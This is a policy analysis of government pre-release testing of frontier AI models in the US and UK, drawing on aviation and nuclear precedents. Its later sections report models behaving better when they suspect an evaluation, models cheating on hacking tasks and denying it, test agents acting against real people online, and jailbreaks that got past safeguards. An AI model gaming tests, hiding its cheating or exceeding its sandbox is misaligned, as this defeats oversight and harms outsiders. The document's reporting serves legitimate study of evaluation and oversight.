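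In aviation, the armed forces and industry had seen the value of voluntary incident reports during the Second World War, long before anyone acted on the idea. The TWA crash came sixteen years after the 1958 hearings. The FAA had its own programme within six months of the crash, and NASA had one within seventeen months. This fits Wilkinson and colleagues' point that in a crisis governments use whatever is ready.

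For AI, this history moderately supports the idea that an existing agency can deepen its contact with companies before a disaster. It gives less support to the idea that a government or an industry will create a new institution in advance. Three institutions are a small sample, and people cite these three because they lasted.

### The 737 MAX and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. An agency may depend on a company for technical knowledge, its staff may work with the company's engineers every day, and politicians may want the industry to prosper. Officials can gradually come to treat the company's deadlines as their own. The best-known recent evidence comes from aviation, the same industry that produced ASRS.

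Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled.

The FAA has to approve new airliner designs but has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf. At Boeing, under an arrangement that began in 2009, these employees reported to Boeing managers. The FAA delegated much of the work on MCAS to them. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the tail about four times as far each time it activated. The FAA officials deciding what pilots needed to learn did not know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS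 out of the pilots' manual.

Some of this was concealment, which can happen even when a regulator has not been captured. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

Other evidence points more directly to capture. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, who thought the MAX's rudder cables needed better protection from engine debris. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying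 while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after many other countries had done so.

In November 2018 an American pilot wrote to ASRS that the MAX's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". NASA's analysts had no power to ground an aircraft, and the FAA, which did, was relying on Boeing's assurances.

The reforms in aviation mostly brought the regulator closer to companies, despite the risk of capture. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who check designs on its behalf, and penalised managers who interfere with them. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, told Congress that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on checking paperwork. The FAA sent more of its own inspectors into the factories. On this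 evidence, the greatest danger is letting a company's employees make the regulator's judgements. Contact between the company and government inspectors is less risky, though Davis-Besse shows that it still carries some risk.

The American and British AI testing bodies don't license models, so they have no approval decisions to delegate. They depend on companies for information, as the FAA does, but have no equivalent of its power to ground aircraft.

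### How far the models fit AI

Anonymous reporting is difficult in frontier AI because there are very few developers. NASA can hide a pilot among many thousands. If an engineer reported a strange event during a very large training run, readers could probably guess the company and perhaps the team, even after an analyst had removed every name. INPO's method would also be hard to apply, because AI companies compete directly for customers and researchers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers watch them work for two weeks.

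AI products also change much faster. American nuclear plants are about 42 years old on average, so an inspector who spends a year or two learning one can use that knowledge for the rest of the posting. A frontier model may be out of date within a year. An assessor placed inside an AI company would do better to learn how the company trains, tests and secures its models, since those practices probably last longer than any one model. Even in aviation, where a design takes years, the officials who most needed to know about a late change to one piece of software were unaware of it.

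AI has no settled safety standard either. A resident inspector can check a nuclear plant's operations against its licence and decades of federal rules. An AI assessor often has to judge whether a result is worrying, which leaves the company more room to argue. The lack of rules also weakens the incentive to report that aviation relies on. The FAA can offer pilots a waiver because it could otherwise fine them or suspend their licences. An AI engineer who reports a near miss will often have broken no government rule and is more likely to fear losing their job, which a regulator's waiver would not prevent.

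## The US testing centre and its agreements with developers

Voluntary agreements between frontier developers and a small testing centre in the Commerce Department are the closest thing American AI has to the standing channels of aviation and nuclear power. No accident prompted the first two agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, and to research the models' risks with it. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements.

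### From two companies to five

The voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic outlasted the reporting requirements imposed by executive order. President Trump revoked his predecessor's requirements in January 2025, but the testing continued under his administration. When the institute became CAISI, the U.S. Department of Commerce issued the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, in which Lutnick described the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The centre's work with companies changed less than its public image, and SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, listed voluntary agreements with developers among the tasks Lutnick gave it.

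On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 statement of AI policy. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that on 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to the centre's general site. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* noted that industry observers had taken the announcement for a stable part of the administration's AI policy, and that none of the three companies had answered Reuters'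 questions. NIST's website carries the release, so the removal looks more like confusion than cancellation. Still, the department seemed unsure whether to acknowledge its new agreements, under which the three companies would hand over unreleased models.

### How a test runs

The developer lets the centre's staff use a model before the public can and, according to NIST, "frequently" supplies a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and usually add filters to catch what gets through. If a protected model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers learn something about the safeguards, but not whether the model could give instructions without them. They can find out by testing the unprotected version. This matters because a thief with a copy of the model's weights could remove the safeguards.

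The centre's staff can't judge every answer themselves. To test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, someone has to know which details are dangerous, and most of the Americans who know that work for the Energy Department or its laboratories. In November 2024 the institute therefore set up a taskforce called TRAINS, for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members:

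- the Defense Department, including the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The members design tests and assess risks together, and they try to make models misbehave, which specialists call red-teaming. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, and "conventional military capabilities". NIST adds that the agreements help the government understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition. Officials can therefore use the tests to learn how good American models are, as well as what a criminal might do with one.

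Some testing happens in classified settings because the questions themselves can be secret. For example, a list of the steps where a bomb-maker is likely to get stuck would help someone build a bomb. Most of the developer's engineers lack security clearances, so they may learn that a model did worryingly well on a nuclear test without being able to see the questions. This makes the problem harder to fix and the result harder to dispute.

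After a test, evaluators from other agencies pass on their comments through the taskforce, and the developer decides what to do about them. NIST calls the result "voluntary product improvements". The centre can also test a model again after release, which is worth doing because developers keep updating models and connecting them to new tools.

Microsoft argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that better evaluation takes sustained collaboration between industry, government and researchers, and that isolated tests are not enough. Sustained collaboration helps in practice because a team that has tested a developer's last three models already has working accounts, secure connections and someone to call when a result looks odd.

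### Forty evaluations, mostly unpublished

By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before release, how many involved unprotected versions, or how often a developer changed something as a result.

The published reports don't help much with those questions. The institute released results from its 2024 tests with the British institute. Since then, the model evaluations on NIST's list of the centre's posts have all covered Chinese models: several from DeepSeek in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and then Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 over the summer. Anyone can download these open-weight models, so the centre could test them without asking their makers. The reports show that the centre has competent testers, but they can't show what it gains from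 access to unreleased American models, which is the purpose of the agreements.

The Kimi K3 report covers work that the centre did jointly with UK AISI. UK AISI announced that the model trailed the leading American ones, and the two bodies reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST's list includes no equally plain government assessment of a recent OpenAI or Google model.

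There are decent reasons to keep test results private. A report on an unreleased model would reveal commercial secrets, and a description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. The nuclear industry's INPO also keeps its plant grades private, but a poor grade still raises the owner's insurance premiums. NIST describes no similar consequence for a developer whose model tests badly.

### What the developers fixed

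The best evidence that the agreements achieve something comes from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the American and British bodies, describing weaknesses that government testers had found and the company had then fixed.

OpenAI's main example was ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Early access helped the American centre's staff understand how the system was built, and they later tested the released product. They found two security flaws that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI at first thought its other protections made the flaws harmless, but the testers then combined the flaws with a way of misleading the AI model, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites.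 OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The British institute focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and in GPT-5, the company's main model at the time. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI used some to change its engineering and others to retrain its filters.

Anthropic let both bodies attack successive versions of the filters that guard its Claude models, some before deployment. The testers found several ways to get forbidden requests past the filters. Anthropic patched individual weaknesses and in one case redesigned part of the system because a patch would not have been enough. Anthropic also concluded that testers found more when they had unprotected models and internal documents to work from, and that the subtler weaknesses turned up only after months of repeated attempts and frequent contact between the testers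 and the company. A single week of testing before a launch would probably have missed them.

In a separate project, Anthropic from 2024 let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after America's nuclear weapons, test Claude in a classified setting. The two then built a filter to distinguish conversations about making nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors, medicine or history. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it was willing to share, and Anthropic turned the list into a filter. In tests on artificial conversations, the filter caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. It did raise some in real use, for instance over conversations about events in the Middle East. The agency could not have built the filter alone because it doesn't see Claude's conversations. Without the agency's knowledge,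 Anthropic would have had little confidence in a filter of its own.

These accounts are specific, and a company gains little by inventing a security flaw in its own product. But the companies chose which stories to tell, and all of them end well. The companies also had their own reasons to make each repair, since nobody wants to sell an agent that strangers can hijack. Neither company described a case in which government testers wanted a release delayed and the company disagreed. The accounts are good evidence that cooperation finds and fixes problems when both sides want them fixed, but they don't show what happens when the two sides disagree.

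Company staff or hired testers might have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws without the government, although OpenAI had already looked and misjudged the danger. The nuclear filter probably needed the government. Private security firms can be hired to attack a web product, but they can't supply the government's knowledge of which nuclear questions matter.

### A small office without a permanent head

A developer that gives the centre an unprotected model trusts it to keep the model safe and judge it competently, and the public trusts the centre to report honestly to somebody. In 2026 there were reasons to doubt whether the centre could do all this.

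The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If a specialist costs, say, $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for 40 specialists and no computing. The centre's capacity is somewhat greater than this suggests, because the other agencies in the taskforce bring their own people and laboratories. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is mildly reassuring, though a company may also prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator that could block a release.

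The centre's leadership has been unstable too. The AI researcher Collin Burns became its head in April 2026 but left after four days. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites a Washington Post report that the administration forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic. The administration was then in open conflict with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose.

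The reported motive was a quarrel with Anthropic, although one could defend a rule against putting a former employee of the company in charge of testing its models as a precaution against regulatory capture. The episode may make recruitment harder, because most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a frontier developer, and they now have to consider whether their last employer will be in favour with the government when they start.

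Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Neither he nor the government gave a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while still running NIST, the centre's parent agency (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By early November the centre still had no permanent director, and other staff had also left. A developer's engineers can keep working with the testers they know, but a dispute about whether a model is ready for release needs someone senior on the government side, and for much of 2026 it was unclear who that would be or how long they would stay.

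### The halt to published reports

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order on early access. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The centre was expected to continue testing and share its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

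The halt was only partial, since the centre's assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and the October guidance on agent incidents all came out after it. NIST has also published draft advice on measuring how much an AI system helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

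Members of both parties objected anyway. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the letter, which appears in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd did not oppose giving the NSA a larger role. He argued that the agency and the centre could work side by side, and that published findings help outside researchers, developers and businesses, who had learned about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models from the centre's reports.

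In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, asked Lutnick to justify the loss of two directors, the removal of documents about the testing agreements and the block on reports. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's own Action Plan it was supposed to research the subject and publish "as appropriate". The security argument does not easily answer this complaint, because a working method of attack is worth keeping secret, but findings on propaganda and censorship seem to be of little use to a hacker.

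Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, but Congress had little reason to expect them. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Lutnick that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her requests covered the department in general, so they are evidence about the department's habits rather than the centre's. But if the centre publishes little about American models and its department does not answer questions from Congress, outsiders have few ways to check the centre's work.

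### Closer to the White House

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The report did not name the three, who would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

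Four weeks later the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two anonymous former government officials said that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. Both stories rely on unnamed sources. They differ on whether anyone is formally moving, but in both the White House office would supervise the centre's officials.

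Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter findings or play them down to please the technology industry. The administration's record in 2026 suggests a slightly different worry, since it was lenient with the industry in general but severe with Anthropic. Officials might find it awkward to learn that a friendly company's model is dangerous or that an unfriendly company's model is safe. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants oversight to stay with a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

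Others think being closer to the president would give the centre more influence, and perhaps more money. They have a point, because important decisions were being made without the centre. 张 reports that it played no central part in June, when the government forced two Anthropic models off the market, and that officials left it off the list of agencies in Gold Eagle, a July programme to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. As at Davis-Besse, good access achieves little if the people with authority don't act. A testing centre whose reports reach those people could do more good than an independent one that nobody consults.

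The centre's findings could carry more weight while officials also gain more say over what those findings are. The evidence up to November better supports the worry about officials' influence. Cairncross, who had helped to stop the public reports, was one of the two officials due to supervise the centre's senior staff. The closer supervision had apparently begun, but the centre did not yet have the larger budget or the permanent director.

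### What a developer could refuse

The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can refuse to sign one, and a company that has signed could presumably still hold back a particular model, supply it only with the safeguards on, or decline a classified test. It could also disagree with the centre's feedback and release the model on the planned date. NIST mentions no penalty for any of this. The centre's main protection is that a refusal might embarrass the company, which is less likely if the public never hears which models the centre has tested.

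Other parts of the government have much more power to compel developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal explained in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials were worried users could get past Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. He called it the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to be shut off. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the department had agreed to lift the controls by 1 July. 张 adds that it did so once Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's security plan.

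The directive took models off the market but did not require any developer to submit a model for testing. Even so, a developer that has watched a rival lose its two newest products for part of a month may be more reluctant to refuse testing. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluations when the government buys AI. A company that wants federal business may therefore face the centre's tests even if it has not signed an agreement with the centre.

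This kind of pressure may get a developer to take part without making it candid. The FAA handed pilots' reports to NASA for that reason. Like NASA, the centre cannot punish anyone, but it belongs to the department that issued the June directive, and its senior staff may soon answer to the White House. Before agreeing to switch the safeguards off, a developer's lawyers could reasonably ask who would see a bad test result.

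After the government lifted the controls on Anthropic, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led standards body for frontier AI as an alternative. His model was FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Google DeepMind had signed its agreement with the centre about two months earlier.

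## The UK AI Security Institute and its dependence on voluntary access

Like the American centre, the British institute depends on developers agreeing to share their models. Most of those developers are American, so the US government can also obstruct access, as it did in September 2026.

### How the institute got its first models

In June 2023, before the institute existed, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The plan was not legally binding and left most practical questions open.

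The companies were slow to follow through. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were pressing the institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and what would happen to the results. Politico reported in April that most of the companies had still not let the institute test a model before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country. Some of this may have been deliberate delay, but it is hard for a company to plan a launch around a test of unknown length.

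Access had improved by June 2024, when Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institute shared its test results with its American counterpart under a memorandum the two governments had signed in April.

Developers also benefit from sharing models with the institute, because they get free testing from people who know how such systems are built. UK AISI tells recruits that it has "priority access to top models" and senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

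The British government later signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The OpenAI memorandum provides for sharing technical information with the institute, and the Google DeepMind one covers joint safety research, including access to some of the company's own models and data. None is legally binding. They give both sides agreed subjects and a reason to keep meeting, but a company that ignores its memorandum risks little beyond embarrassment. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda also deal with economic growth and public services, so ministers want investment from the same companies they want tested thoroughly.

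### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes tested two models together in late 2024, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests and compared each model with similar ones already on the market. They tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking, writing software, and improving other AI systems. They also tested Claude's safeguards.

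NIST published figures for two of the American tests. In one, the models attempted 40 publicly available hacking challenges. In the other, they tried to make machine-learning models faster or more accurate. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant the largest improvement that human experts had achieved.

| American test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
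|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improvement to machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

The British institute tested models on a set of hacking problems, some of them private. Claude solved 36% of those at the level the institute calls "cybersecurity apprentice", compared with 29% for the best older model. Part of o1's advantage in the American hacking test came from solving three cryptography problems that no other model had solved.

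These differences were modest, and neither model appeared to bring a sudden increase in danger. The safeguard results were worse. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its rules) on Claude, and most of them worked.

The institutes called the findings preliminary because they had worked for a short time with limited resources. The companies could act on the results before launch, but the institutes did not publish the Claude results until four weeks after the model's release, or the o1 results until about two weeks after that model's release. Still, the exercise showed that two governments could test the same unreleased model without delaying its launch for long.

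### From what a model can do to what it will do

By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. Its first public overview of the results covered cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

The institute found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, but this took longer with newer models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the search for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. The time testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The government says the institute worked with companies on their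 safeguards, so cooperation may explain some of the increase. But the companies also had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, and the figure doesn't show how much of the increase was due to cooperation.

In 2026 the institute paid more attention to how models tend to behave. It tested whether pre-release versions of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research if a company used them to conduct that research. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models in another study had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

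The same month, agents the institute was testing used their internet access to act against real people outside the test. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, before resuming most of its testing at the end of September. A company that hands over a model with its safeguards off has to trust the testers to contain it, which the institute failed to do in July.

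### When the model suspects a test

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. In December 2026 the institute published evidence that this is becoming harder to assume. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's pre-deployment tests to track how easily an overseer can catch a model doing something undesirable. They concluded that many of the properties overseers rely on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

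In a test before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the research, and the figure also appears in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

A model might suspect a test and still do what it would have done anyway. But if suspicion changes its behaviour, tests can understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.4% of them (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%). If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, it will misbehave in 10% of cases there, about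 seven times the measured rate.

There is some evidence of such a gap in a closely related model. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The results are very tentative, according to peralice, who spent only a couple of days on this and used one task.

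In 43% of its own behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can say how far to discount a good result. The 43% is not comparable with the institute's 96%, because a model can consider that it is being tested without changing what it does.

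Tests of ability are more reliable than tests of behaviour. If a model writes a working attack during a test, it can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. A poor score is weaker evidence that it can't, since a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. Governments can therefore still rely on pre-release tests to discover some dangers, but a clean result on a behaviour test is now a much weaker reason to approve a model.

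The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws a similar conclusion from an earlier model. It argues that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main safeguard, and that gradual release, monitoring in use, incident handling and repeated authorisation should carry more weight. This supports an ongoing relationship rather than a single inspection before launch. Companies would also have to provide more, because a developer that gives testers access to a model for two weeks has not agreed to share data on how customers use it.

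### The White House asks to go first

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations in the United States without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The independent evaluator METR (2026) did have access to the model before release, for ten business days. The institute still had access to OpenAI's models, and tested the new Astra model that week.

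The Financial Times first reported that Anthropic had withheld access to Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed fears that American developers were becoming more "protectionist". The Cabinet Office said only that the institute was still collaborating closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

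On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

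The American reason was national security, as the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, so a government that gets access first can start repairs earlier. A senior official also told Politico that the developers were American companies and that the administration had followed the same policy with each new frontier model.

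The official's account of past policy is hard to reconcile with the British institute's testing of Astra in early September. The Americans may have finished testing it by then, in which case the policy was the same and only the timing differed. Otherwise, the White House was applying the rule to some models and not others.

In June the US government had stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and Jones reports that this had already raised British fears of a sudden cut-off. Testing second is also a problem because, if the American review ends just before launch, British testers get the model at about the same time as its customers, unless the company delays the launch for them. Anthropic has said that testers needed months of work to find the subtler weaknesses in its filters.

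On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Reuters reported that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had responded to questions (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The later test of Mythos 5.2 supports the Telegraph report, because it shows that the institute was again examining an unreleased Anthropic model by early November.

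### Access that needs two permissions

The dispute lasted about six weeks, and nobody has pointed to any resulting harm. But it showed that good relations with the companies do not guarantee the institute access. Apparently, Anthropic and the institute had not fallen out, and the institute lost access because a third party objected.

It probably mattered that access was voluntary, because Anthropic could agree to the White House's request without breaking British law or paying a penalty. The company had strong reasons to agree, since the US government had forced two of its products off the market in June. OpenAI had had less trouble with Washington recently, but it also had a great deal to lose.

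A British law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in the UK would have made it more expensive for a company to comply with the American request, but it would not have guaranteed British testers access. If the US government forbade a company to share a model and the UK government refused to let it sell the model untested, the company would probably delay its British launch. The delay would give Britain some protection from that product, but its testers would not have seen the model, and criminals abroad who obtained it could still use it against British targets.

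The institute has not asked for powers of this kind. On 12 October, the day after the news of the reversal, Narayan was due to give a speech saying that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. In a post the same day, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and invited them to help work out good practice. This is consistent with its role as a research body, and is also what one would expect from an organisation whose work depends on the companies' consent.

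An agreement between the two governments would address the American veto more directly. It could let both countries test at the same time, as they did in 2024, or limit how long the country that tests first can make the other wait. The memorandum of April 2024 was a start, but it covered only cooperation between the two testing institutes, and the September request came from a White House office outside it. A minister eventually had to raise the matter with Washington.

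## The June 2026 US order on early government access to models

The White House's request that British testers wait their turn matches the sequence in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the US government first examines the models that are best at hacking, then a chosen group of partners gets access, and then the public does. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could qualify as a partner.

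### How the order came about

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it to only a handful of organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their systems before others had the same tool. Anthropic called this scheme Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar one called Daybreak. Each company chose which organisations got early access.

Trump was due to sign an order on early government access to models on 21 May but called it off. Burg and Worcester (2026), in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, report that he signed a revised text on 2 June. Officials had reportedly briefed the leading developers beforehand, and the White House wanted their chief executives at the ceremony. The law firm WilmerHale, in its briefing *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), took this as a sign that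 the administration thought the plan depended on industry support. This reading is plausible because companies can decline to take part.

Some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Trump had scrapped Biden's order about sixteen months earlier, so his officials were partly rebuilding what it had set up. This supports keeping channels open between emergencies, although nobody can know whether the old arrangement would have prepared officials for Mythos.

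### What the order sets up

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work on frontier models. These agencies need only consult the Commerce Department, whose centre already had testing agreements with five developers.

The three agencies had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be covered if it was poor at hacking.

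In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a company do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- choose those partners together with the government.

Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the partners get the model. Press accounts often describe them as ending at the public release, which could come much later. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered the government one week would still be within the order's terms.

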